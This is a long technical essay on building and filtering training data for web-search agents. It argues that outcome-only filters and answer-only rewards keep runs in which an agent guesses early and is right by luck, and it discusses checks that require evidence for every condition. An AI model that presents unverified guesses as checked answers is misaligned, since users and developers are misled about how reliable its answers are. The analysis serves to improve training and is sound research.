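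An agent then collects facts from different kinds of sources, including web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps, so that one page is unlikely to cover several clues. It also derives facts that probably don't appear on any page. For example, if one record lists artist A as performing at a venue and another lists artist B there, the question can include the fact that both performed at the same venue. Other derived facts are counts, such as how many of a film's cast members have won a particular award, or numerical comparisons, such as between the ages of a scientist and their advisor.

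A language model picks facts from this pool that each narrow down the answer only a little. For Marie Curie, it would choose "worked at a university in France" over "won Nobel Prizes in two sciences". Many people have worked at a university in France, but several facts like this together can still fit only one person.

When another agent writes the question, it leaves out intermediate names and replaces the remaining specifics with vaguer descriptions that are still true but not much use as search queries. For example, "1863" can become "the second half of the nineteenth century", an age of 42 can become a multiple of six, and Canada can become a North American country that does not border Mexico.

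Finally, a strong search agent attempts each draft. If it succeeds with fewer calls than a set threshold, FORT looks for the shortcut and removes it. The answer to one draft question was the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. Two clues, that the Soviet Union shot the target down and that it had come from a place with four runways, were enough to identify the incident and therefore the year. Another clue, that the digits of the film's running time in minutes added up to 10, left only one film from that year. The revised question replaces these clues with "a certain country during the Cold War", an international airport, and a digit sum that is a multiple of 5, so the solver also has to use the clues about the plot and the composer.

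If the agent fails on a draft, the clues may be too vague. One draft about a politician mentioned a party with headquarters in "a certain European capital", and an unrelated person also fitted the description. The revision narrows this to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe. Blurring a clue always carries this risk because more people can then fit it. Deng and colleagues also check by hand that the questions are valid.

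According to an earlier version of the paper, the repairs raised the number of calls for drafts with short routes from 33.9 to 82.7 and delayed the first exposure from round 12.4 to round 31.4. Drafts that the agent had failed to solve became solvable, with an average of 123.0 calls.

*SearchArt* also starts from obscure entities, expands a graph of facts by searching the web, and hides names, dates and numbers. A language model then lengthens the reasoning behind each question, and keeps the longer version only if the evidence still determines a single answer. A weaker model attempts each question from memory and then with tools before a strong agent records any training runs.

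The main difference is in how *SearchArt* selects the parts of the graph that become questions. It ranks them by the average number of connections per entity, by depth and by width, and by how widely the evidence is spread across sources. The first three describe the intended structure, which by Deng and colleagues' argument guarantees nothing if one query can bypass it. The measure of spread is closer to what matters, since it bears on whether one page can verify several clues. With $n_i$ facts from source $i$, it is

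$$\text{ESD} = \frac{\sigma(n)}{\mu(n)},$$

the standard deviation of these counts divided by their mean. This is an awkward measure for the purpose. Ten facts from ten different sources give 0, because the counts are all equal, while nine facts from one source and one from another give 0.8. So the value rises as the evidence becomes less evenly spread, and a ranking that wants dispersed evidence would have to prefer low values. Ten facts from a single source also give 0, so it would need a separate rule for that case. *SearchArt* adds further checks on the recorded runs themselves, but it doesn't report on its question design separately from the rest of its training.

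### What the controls changed

The earlier version of the FORT paper tests the controls by removing them one after another from 2,000 questions and running the same agent each time. The questions in each row below also lack the controls removed in the rows above.

| Control removed | Agent's accuracy | Search calls | Round of first exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 141.9 | 46.5 |
| Loops in the graph | 36.5% | 124.8 | 42.7 |
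| Obscure entities | 42.7% | 101.2 | 39.6 |
| Derived facts | 53.2% | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| Varied sources | 57.4% | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Weak facts preferred | 65.0% | 69.5 | 35.3 |
| Blurred names and numbers | 81.6% | 43.7 | 11.8 |

Blurring seems to matter most. Removing the other five controls brought the first exposure forward by about 11 rounds in total, and removing blurring brought it forward by more than 23. But Deng and colleagues removed blurring last, when no other control was left to compensate. Removing it first might have had a smaller effect.

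Many clues are still quite specific even with every control in place. In the earlier version, GPT-5.5 examined 200 successful runs on FORT questions and matched each clue to the evidence found for it. For 40.2% of the clues, that evidence alone left only one or two plausible candidates. But the evidence was well spread, with about nine separate sources for every ten clues.

Harder questions are useful only if they produce better agents. Deng and colleagues trained models of three sizes to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs on FORT questions. On BrowseComp, the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, improved from 62.9% to 83.3%, close to the teacher's 84.4%. The smallest, with 4 billion, improved from 53.2% to 74.4%. Part of the improvement comes from context management, which lets an agent continue when its history becomes too long. Without it, training still added between 5.3 and 18.9 points.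 These gains show that the runs make good training data, but imitating a teacher this strong on other hard questions would probably help a great deal too.

A better test of the shortcut theory keeps the length of the runs constant. Deng and colleagues trained the same model on four sets of 3,000 trajectories. At about 100 search calls per run, the model trained on existing open data scored 60.7% on BrowseComp, and the one trained on FORT data scored 63.9%. The earlier version had run the same comparison with 12,000 examples per set and an older model:

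| Training data | Search calls | Round of first exposure | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 40 | 9.4 | 47.1% | 54.9% |
| Open | 85 | 16.0 | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Open | 140 | 22.3 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| FORT | 140 | 47.0 | 52.9% | 60.3% |

More than tripling the length of the open runs added 2.4 points on BrowseComp, and switching to FORT runs of the same length added another 3.4. This would be expected if an agent learns more from the searching before the answer appears than from the searching after it.

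The differences are small, though. If each score comes from a single pass over BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, a difference between two independent scores near 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gap of 3.2 could be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the earlier comparison, with a different model, went in the same direction on both benchmarks. The cause is harder to establish, because FORT questions differ from the open ones in topic, source and wording style as well as in their shortcuts. BrowseComp questions are also built from vague clues about obscure things, so a model trained on FORT has practised on questions more like the test. A cleaner experiment would train on two versions of the same questions, with and without the short routes, and keep the length of the runs equal.

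The controls also apply to the question, not to what the agent does with it. In an ideal FORT question every clue is necessary, so an agent has to verify all the conditions to identify the answer, and three can't happen to suffice. But the agent can still stop early and guess. Suppose the composer question were of this kind, and an agent used 140 calls to verify four of the conditions, leaving three composers who met them all. If it picked one at random, it would be right a third of the time. A correct run like this would look good on all three diagnostics despite the lucky guess, because it would use many calls, the answer would first appear late, and the agent would name it only after finding it in a search result.

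## Why a check on the final answer lets lucky guesses through

A well-written question makes guessing harder, but some guesses will still be right, and developers depend on a filter to remove them. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from chains of eight links between Wikipedia articles, had a search agent attempt each question five times, and kept only the runs with the right answer. They claim that this outcome-only filter ensures that the runs reflect "real, meaningful, and goal-directed search behavior" and not random exploration or hallucination.

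The claim matters little to their own project, because they don't train a model to imitate the runs. They collect documents that the agent found but didn't cite, and use them as distractors in long reading exercises for another model. A lucky run can supply good distractors too. They acknowledge that this second model can also be right by chance. In one example, it correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" after picking the wrong song, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance", at an intermediate step. Their training reward therefore gives more credit to correct responses that mention more of the names along the chain.

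Other developers use the same filter to choose runs for imitation, and for them it matters how many of the kept runs are lucky.

### The lucky share of kept runs

Suppose that an attempt at a question has probability $s$ of finding evidence for every condition and ending in the right answer. Any other attempt is right with probability $g$. The filter then keeps a fraction $s$ of all attempts because they are verified and right, and a further fraction $(1-s)g$ because they are right without full evidence. The lucky share of the kept runs is

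$$L = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

This slightly overcounts, since an agent can occasionally rule out every rival without checking every condition.

With $g = 0.10$ and a thousand attempts, $s = 0.60$ gives 600 verified runs and 400 others. Of those 400, 40 have the right answer, so 40 of the 640 runs the filter keeps are lucky, or about 6%. If $s = 0.05$, there are 50 verified runs and 950 others, of which 95 are right, so the lucky share is 95 out of 145, or about 66%. The filter removes nine tenths of the unverified runs in both cases, but the lucky share is higher on the harder question because it has fewer verified runs and more unverified ones.

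| Chance of a verified success ($s$) | $g = 0.01$ | $g = 0.10$ | $g = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.7% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.30 | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 66% | 85% |

If the agent can never verify the answer, $s$ is 0 and every kept run is lucky. Such questions can still enter the data. With $g = 0.10$ and five attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is $1 - 0.9^5$, so 41% of these questions yield a kept run. With sixteen attempts, the number Li and colleagues used for OpenResearcher, 81% do.

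These last figures assume that the attempts are independent. An agent that makes the same guess on every attempt at a question would be right on 10% of the questions, and the filter would keep all its runs on those. The formula also assumes that the gold answer is right.

A more doubtful assumption is that $g$ stays the same as questions get harder. Vague clues about obscure people make both verification and guessing harder. If $s$ falls from 0.60 to 0.05 while $g$ falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the lucky share rises only from 6% to 16%. To keep it at 6%, $g$ would have to fall to about 0.0035. Selecting hard questions can therefore raise the lucky share a great deal, but the increase depends on how hard the answers are to guess.

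In mathematics, the share of correct final answers that follow from a faulty solution rises with difficulty. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had annotators with doctoral-level training look for the first error in solutions written by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems from the MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models differed little, and all did worse on harder problems.

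Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found the same pattern when they grouped problems by how often a model solved them. On problems the model solved less often, a larger share of its correct answers had flawed reasoning behind them. They used a language model as the judge, and they report that many such judges are too strict, for instance penalizing unsimplified fractions. A faulty step in a proof also isn't quite the same as a missing check in a search, and some of the errors may not have affected the answer.

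### When guesses are often right

The value of $g$ is easiest to see in multiple-choice tests. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on those pieces of its own reasoning that led to the right answer. One of their tests has five options per question, so a random choice is right 20% of the time, and simple rules such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question reach about 30%. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics problem about pairs of magnets in which the model mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole, concluded that they attract, and still chose the right option. Questions that ask for a small number are also easy to guess.

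In most unverified runs, the agent has evidence for some of the conditions, so $g$ depends on how many candidates remain. With three composers left, for example, $g$ is about a third. An agent that named a composer at random would almost never be right, because search questions have no list of options. $g$ can be higher than a third if the search engine lists the best-known candidate first and the question writer happened to choose a well-known answer.

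Famous answers also raise $g$ because the model may already associate them with the clues, as with the question that led an agent to name Cleopatra before searching. To counter this, the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hiding key names in each question and discarding any question the model can answer without tools. This lowers $g$ for guesses from memory, but not for guesses among the last few candidates of a search.

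Their filter keeps runs in which the final answer is correct, no tool call failed, and no query appears twice. The short composer run meets all three criteria.

### Selecting hard questions and cheap runs

Developers often choose questions by how many attempts succeed. *SlimSearcher* (2026) runs each question four times and keeps it only if some attempts are right and some are wrong, to find tasks that are "challenging yet solvable". But if $g = 0.10$, a question that the agent can never verify will pass this test about 34% of the time, because one to three lucky guesses in four attempts look the same as partial ability.

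*SlimSearcher* then picks the shortest correct run, measured by tool calls and text combined, and calls it the "Minimal Necessary Path". This removes pointless searches, but it also favours runs that skipped necessary ones, since skipping a check makes a run shorter. Suppose that $s = 0.30$ and $g = 0.10$, and that lucky runs are always shorter than verified ones. On the questions that pass the four-attempt test, picking a correct run at random would give a lucky one 19% of the time, while picking the shortest would give a lucky one 29% of the time. The real effect would be smaller, because some verified runs are shorter than some lucky ones.

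Keeping only one correct run per question, as Lin and colleagues also do, can raise the share of lucky guesses in the data. Suppose half the questions have $s = 0.60$ and half have $s = 0.05$, with $g = 0.10$ throughout and five attempts at each. If the developers keep every correct run, most come from the easier questions, and 17% of the total are lucky. If they keep one per question, the lucky share rises to 27%, because more of the data comes from the harder questions, where a correct answer is least informative. Developers still have a good reason to limit the number of runs per question, since the limit stops easy questions from dominating.

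Some developers no longer rely on the outcome alone. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, includes instructions for a judge that must read each run in full. According to these instructions, final success or failure isn't enough to decide whether a run is worth training on.

### Equal credit in training

A lucky run that passes the filter counts for as much in training as a verified one. Zelikman and colleagues show this by writing their filter as a form of reinforcement learning. Let $x_i$ be a question, $y_i$ its gold answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model $M$ produces. The direction in which training moves the model is

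$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_M(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i) \,\big].$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the change that would make the run more likely. Wrong runs therefore drop out, and every correct run has the same weight, whatever its reasoning.

Developers can refine this by leaving faulty turns out of the loss, so that the student still reads them but doesn't learn to write them. *Iris* (2026), which describes a search agent, notes that when a question is near the limit of the teacher's ability, even a correct run may contain a redundant search, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or reasoning that doesn't match the action. A lucky run may contain none of these faults. Every search in the short composer run is reasonable, but the agent answered when it should have searched again.

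Reinforcement learning also gives lucky and verified runs equal credit when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a student model attempts a question eight times under GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Two runs reach the right answer and verify it, two reach it by luck, and four are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the lucky and verified runs all get the same advantage, (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.

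| Runs | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Advantage if only verified runs earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 verified | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 lucky | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

All four correct runs get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces both the early stop in the lucky runs and the careful checks in the verified ones.

This isn't the whole effect, because the wrong runs count as well. Six of the eight runs were unverified, and their average advantage is $(2 - 4)/6$, or about −0.33. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this. Let sound reasoning lead to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, where $\sigma$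 is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for sound reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for unsound reasoning}.$$

Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average and unsound reasoning less likely, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

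The argument is weakest on the hardest questions. When $p$ is close to 0, so is the average penalty for unsound reasoning. If a group contains one lucky run, seven wrong ones and no verified run, the lucky run gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong run −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces the one guess that worked, and because the advantages average to zero, it doesn't discourage guessing overall.

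Training a student model to imitate filtered runs doesn't penalize early answers even on average. Of the same eight attempts, the filter discards the four wrong ones, which show that answering early usually fails. The student is then trained on four successful runs, two that checked everything and two that stopped early.

### Lucky answers under a near-perfect checker

A more accurate comparison with the gold answer would still let lucky guesses through. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, using mathematics problems, where the program that marks answers makes almost no mistakes. They collected solutions from two open 30-billion-parameter models, cut off the last tenth of the reasoning, and had the model finish again from there. If the first nine tenths had settled the problem, the new ending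 should nearly always reach the same answer.

When the model finished short, correct solutions to hard problems again, the new endings were right only 74% of the time on average. The discrepancy was larger for shorter solutions. Many wrong solutions also led to the right answer when the model finished them again, so an answer-only reward had penalised reasoning that was largely sound.

The result shows that a correct answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning when the solution is short and the problem is hard, the combination *SlimSearcher* selects for in search runs. The 74% doesn't mean that 26% of those solutions were guesses, because a sound solution can still go wrong in its last tenth, and choosing correct solutions favors those that got lucky in those final steps.

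Qian and colleagues then trained with the new measure, replacing each solution's reward with the average score of eight new endings. This roughly doubled the computing needed to generate solutions. If a solution with a wrong answer earned an above-average reward this way, they swapped in one of its correct endings. To discourage premature guessing, they left correct solutions with low rewards as they were. One model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, rose from 89.6% to 95.4%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 91.5%. Generating eight times as many ordinary solutions raised it to only 91.9%.

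That advantage amounts to only a few problems, since an AIME has 30. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each training run by its scores on the same tests. The other model gained less over GRPO, scoring 90.0% against 89.0%, and on one of two programming tests the new method was no better than the ordinary methods. Still, two new endings per solution were enough to produce most of the gain on the 2026 AIME.

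Adding a length penalty to ordinary GRPO made solutions ever shorter and less accurate. The new reward gave a bonus for brevity only to solutions that were reliably correct, and no version of the model averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per problem, however large the bonus.

Regenerating the ending of a search agent's run will not catch every lucky guess, because it shows whether the model had settled on an answer, not whether it had evidence for one. If we cut the short composer run just before its answer, after the agent has written that this must be the person, the model will name Composer A almost every time. The experiments by Qian and colleagues hint at this limit. When they kept 99% of the reasoning, the text often already contained the answer, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell back to 90.6%.

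### Spurious programs

Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a computer program, were working on this problem by 2016. To avoid writing a program for every training question, they often gave the learner only the right answer. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) use a table of race results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand. One program finds the last row with a first place and reads off the country. Another reads off the country from the row with the longest time, which happens to be the same row. Pasupat and Liang call the second program spurious, because it would fail if the table changed.

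They therefore generated altered versions of the tables, asked crowdworkers to answer the question for some of them, and discarded programs whose answers differed from the crowdworkers'. This removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) uses no crowdworkers. It runs all the candidate programs on other data and drops those whose results differ most from the majority's, which works only if the spurious programs don't produce the same results as each other. Zhang and Li apply the same idea to agents by deleting and reversing biology data, but nobody can easily alter the web for an agent that searches it.

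Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, measured how many programs reach the same correct answer. Their learner had to carry out instructions such as moving the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right final scene for each training example, and almost none of them matched the meaning of the instructions. One of the wrong programs moved the person in the red shirt to the first position, which would teach the learner that "yellow hat" means "red shirt".

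They also explained why learners tend to settle on spurious programs over correct ones. The learner tries programs to which it already assigns high probability, so it usually finds a spurious one first, and rewarding that program makes the learner more likely to try it again. Short programs are easier to find at the start because fewer choices have to be right. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, about 99% of the update goes to the spurious program, although both receive the same reward. A search agent starts with far more knowledge than these learners had, but if it already tends to stop early, it too will produce more short lucky runs than long verified ones.

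### Outcome and process feedback in mathematics

Zelikman and colleagues applied answer filtering to language models' written reasoning. They assumed that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. This claim is weaker and more plausible than Lin and colleagues'. Accuracy on the five-option questions rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. On questions that both models had answered correctly, crowdworkers were also 30% more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the original model's.

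When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more random to collect more training data, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became nonsense. The team left open how to filter out bad reasoning when chance often gives the right answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained to imitate human solutions with one rewarded only for right answers. On grade-school problems, their error rates on the final answer were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But when the answer was right, the imitation-trained model had made an error in its reasoning 11.4% of the time, and the answer-rewarded model 19.8%. The answer-rewarded model once wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got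 the right number of face masks. The human raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues got a result more favourable to outcome feedback when they trained a separate model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77%. Rewarding the solver with these predictions instead of the answers cut its reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They attributed this partly to the subject, since a wrong step in a sum usually makes the answer wrong, and warned that it might not hold elsewhere. It seems less likely to hold for search, where skipping a check doesn't change the answer if the candidate was right.

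Even in mathematics, a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning only in a narrow set of cases. Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 3.5% of correct answers on the same collection of grade-school problems, but in more than half of those on the hardest olympiad set.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, came closest to isolating the harm done by lucky solutions. They trained small models to pick the best of many solutions to a problem, using the same training solutions each time but different labels. Labels for each step worked best. When each solution had a single label, labels from a large model that had learned to judge steps worked noticeably better than labels from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this difference to solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the answer check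 had marked as good. They didn't go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scores the whole solution against a list of criteria. The resulting model had 71% fewer "miracle steps", in which the right answer appears without a valid derivation, than a model rewarded for answers (50 cases versus 175). Unverified assumptions fell less, from 213 to 167.

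## The case for verifying every condition, and the objections

Some developers already require more than a matching answer. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trains an agent to answer questions about images, has GPT-4o check every step of a run, partly to exclude answers reached by "lucky guessing", and discards runs with fewer than three tool calls. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) has a second agent check intermediate results and the final answer with web tools, so that the checks become part of the training text. A more exact rule would keep a run only if its tool results contain evidence that its answer meets every condition of the question.

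### The argument

The case for that rule has four premises:

1. The question writer guarantees only that all the conditions together single out the answer.
2. An agent can't know that some of the conditions are enough unless it has ruled out everyone else who meets them.
3. A model trained on recorded runs copies the point at which those runs stop.
4. On a new question, the condition the model skips may be the one that separates the right answer from a rival.

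The first two are logical, as long as the question has exactly one answer. The last two are empirical and could be wrong, because students might copy the teacher's searches more than its stopping points, and the conditions they skip might usually be redundant.

### Counting the rivals

Suppose there are 10,000 composers, and each of the five conditions in the composer question holds for one in ten of them, independently of the others. Composer A meets all five. The table shows how many other composers we should expect to meet the conditions an agent has verified, and how often the agent would be right if it picked at random from everyone who meets them.

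| Conditions verified | Expected rivals | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 95% |

An agent that stops after checking three conditions has done more than half of the checking but gives the right answer only a tenth of the time. An outcome-only filter keeps the runs in that tenth and discards the rest.

The last row is below 100% because about one question in ten written this way has a second composer who meets all five conditions.

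Real conditions are rarely independent. With $N$ composers besides A, the expected number of rivals after $k$ conditions is

$$N \cdot P(c_1) \cdot P(c_2 \mid c_1) \cdots P(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}),$$

so the value of a check depends on how rare the condition is among the composers who are still in the running. Suppose half of those who meet the first three conditions also wrote an opera on a folk tale, because such operas were in fashion at conservatories. The fourth check then leaves five rivals instead of one, and a random pick is right only 20% of the time. If the year of death is independent of the rest, the chance of a second complete match rises to 39%.

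Correlation can also make checks rule out more candidates. If most conservatory teachers had trained as musicians since childhood, perhaps only one in a hundred of those born in port towns had first studied law. Three conditions would then leave one rival candidate instead of ten. An agent would have to know a lot about composers to tell which of these situations it was in.

### When a few conditions are enough

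Deng and colleagues rightly point out that a solver doesn't need to verify every condition if it has evidence for an identifying subset, a group of conditions that only the gold answer meets. Sometimes the wording of a question shows that one condition is enough. If the question said that the composer wrote the first opera in a particular language, only one person could fit. Most conditions don't indicate this, so the agent has to rule out rival candidates some other way.

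*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents with misleading documents, has a formula for what this takes. Let $H$ be everything the agent has retrieved and $K(H)$ the true facts it contains. Let $\Omega$ be all the ways the complete records could turn out, and $g(\omega)$ the right answer if they turn out as $\omega$. The answers that are still possible are

$$\mathcal{A}(H) = \{\, g(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega,\ \omega \models K(H) \,\}.$$

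The evidence identifies the answer when only one member is left. Refuting one rival removes that rival and may leave others.

If the question has exactly one answer, evidence that A meets all five conditions rules out every other candidate. Checking three conditions against a complete list of the conservatory's teachers can do the same. Verifying every condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a filter that requires it will discard some sound runs. That loss matters most on hard questions, where a developer may have only one or two good runs.

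But the list has to be complete. For tasks that select from a group, *DRNOISE* requires a defined set of candidates and sufficiently complete records, because otherwise a candidate who seems absent might only be missing from the records. Agents on the open web rarely have such a list. Without one, verifying the last two conditions for A probably also takes less work than finding ten unknown rivals and ruling each one out.

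### Whether the skipped condition matters later

One objection to the third premise is that a student learns mainly how to search, and that where a particular run stops has little influence on it. Training does push the student to answer at the point where the teacher did, but only experiments can show how far this habit spreads to other questions.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains agents in fictional worlds, describes a habit that did spread from training to real questions. Some of its training questions included a rare attribute, such as an exact date of birth, and pasting the whole question into the search tool often brought up the right document. Agents trained on these questions pasted real questions into their first search in the overwhelming majority of runs. When that failed, they almost always rephrased the same query. In one published comparison, an agent trained without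 the rare attributes broke the question into steps and answered it correctly, while an agent trained with them failed. This habit concerns how to search, not when to stop, but it also came from questions where one clue could be enough to find the answer.

On the fourth premise, skipping conditions is harmless when a question has many redundant clues. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, offer indirect evidence on how often skipped conditions matter. They had a model answer each question up to four times, then searched for evidence on every condition for each candidate answer. They marked each condition as supported, contradicted or not found, and chose the candidate with the most supported conditions.

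With this rule, GPT-5-mini answered 60.5% of a sample of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. When the researchers counted "not found" as supported, its accuracy fell to 50.5%, only one point above the 49.5% it achieved with a single attempt. Gemini-3-flash's accuracy fell less, from 66.5% to 64.5%. Both models also lost accuracy on a second benchmark.

Part of the loss probably comes from the stopping rule. The method stops at the first candidate with a perfect score, and under the lenient rule any candidate without a contradiction has one. "Not found" also means that the model looked for evidence and failed to find it, which counts against a candidate, while an unexamined condition does not. Still, the absence of a contradiction was clearly a poor reason to accept an answer.

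### What checking costs

Extra checks add searches, both when developers record the runs and whenever the trained model answers a user's question. Much of this searching may be wasteful. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined 523 searches by Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning. In 27.3% of cases, the model would have answered correctly if it had been made to answer before searching. On 10 of the 200 questions, it had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

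That measure treats a lucky guess as a good reason to stop, because it checks only whether the answer matches. The model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without searching, and any search on those questions would count as unnecessary, even one that turned a guess into a supported answer. *SAAS* (2026), which penalises searches after the agent has sufficient evidence, also counts searching as excessive when the model could have answered from memory. *HALT* (2026) fits the case for verification better, because it stops an agent based on how much evidence the agent has covered. It reduced redundant searches while mostly preserving accuracy, though only in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

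More searching doesn't necessarily produce more evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found 19 claims where the first search missed complete evidence that was in the collection. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any dataset.

Ko and colleagues compared two ways of making an agent check more. In one, they made the agent continue up to three times when it tried to answer, each time reminding it to check that it had verified all the conditions. In the other, they showed it an updated list of the conditions with evidence for each candidate.

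| Method | Accuracy | Correct with every condition supported | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 39.1% | 17% | 43.8 |
| Reminder to check | 41.3% | 32% | 70.5 |
| List of conditions | 50.7% | 32% | 41.6 |

The reminder added about 27 turns and raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, so it was not worth using for accuracy alone. But it nearly doubled the share of runs usable as training data. The list did as well on that measure without the extra turns, so many of those turns seem to come from losing track of what remains to be checked. However, updating the list also takes computing, which the turn count doesn't include.

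How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts casual conversation, where stopping early is usually adequate, with legal research, which requires exhaustive coverage. A developer could reasonably train a quick assistant to stop sooner than a research agent, but would still want the assistant to distinguish its guesses from answers it had checked.

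### Conditions that nobody can confirm

Some conditions are too vague to settle. If Composer A came from a town with a small river harbour, two careful judges could disagree about whether the town counts as a port town. Others are precise but poorly documented. When Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, they removed 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, because few documents state the distance between two arbitrary places.

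A strict filter would reject every run on such questions, including careful ones. An agent that has learned never to answer while a condition is unverified might also keep searching indefinitely. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests agents on questions with a missing or false premise. On one question that depended on an unknowable fact, Qwen3.6-27B used all eight of its allowed searches on Olympic schedules, future hosts and related clues, then neither answered nor said that it couldn't.

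Developers can avoid much of this by confirming that evidence exists for every condition before they record any runs. But the training data would then favour well-documented subjects, and the agent would get little practice at admitting that it can't find something. Developers could also use a softer score. When Zhao and colleagues gave half credit for "not found", accuracy stayed within half a point of the strict rule for both models on both benchmarks. However, that result concerns choosing between answers, and a developer choosing training runs also has to set a minimum score.

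### Faulty questions and second answers

The first premise fails if a second answer meets every condition. *Bathys* (2026) found a BrowseComp question that fits both its gold answer, the actor Rishi Kapoor, and another actor, Matthew Modine. Of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Zhao and colleagues found errors in 10, including some with several fully supported answers. Deng and colleagues wrote questions for training, and in a manual audit, 94% of those that had needed no repair had a unique answer. Among the drafts that an agent had at first failed to solve, repairs raised the share with a unique answer from 72% to 90%.

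Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for second answers on a much larger scale. Five search models attempted 49,938 questions 16 times each. The researchers excluded answers that matched the gold answer, as well as all of a model's answers to any question for which it never found the gold answer. Four language models then judged whether each remaining attempt contained enough evidence for its answer. An answer counted as a valid alternative if at least three of them judged the evidence sufficient. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of these verdicts.

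They found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions overall and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue. One question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The gold answer is Warner Music Group, but the performer, Rodney Crowell, also recorded for a label owned by Sony. An agent could verify every condition in the question, answer "Sony Music Entertainment" and still not match the gold answer.

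Some of the alternatives differ only in detail, such as Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople for a place of death. Many of the questions also follow a chain of facts and lack the overlapping conditions of a BrowseComp question, so these rates probably overstate the problem for questions like the one about the composer.

Zhang and colleagues then added the alternatives to the gold answers and rewarded a model for covering them. If at least one of the model's answers matched, the reward was

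$$R = 1 - 0.4\,(1 - \text{F1}),$$

where F1 combines the share of its answers that were valid with the share of valid answers that it gave. Naming one of two valid answers earns about 0.87. If Warner were the only gold answer, the Sony run would earn 0.1, for correct formatting alone. Across four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for one trained on the same questions with single gold answers. Part of the gain may come from permission to name several answers, though wrong extras lower the score.

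A faulty gold answer can do more damage than a missing alternative. Chen and colleagues describe a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were actually two people with the same name. A careful agent might discover this and reject the gold answer, while a careless one would be marked right, so an outcome-only filter would keep only the careless run. A filter that also required evidence for every condition would keep neither run, which wastes the question but doesn't teach the mistake.

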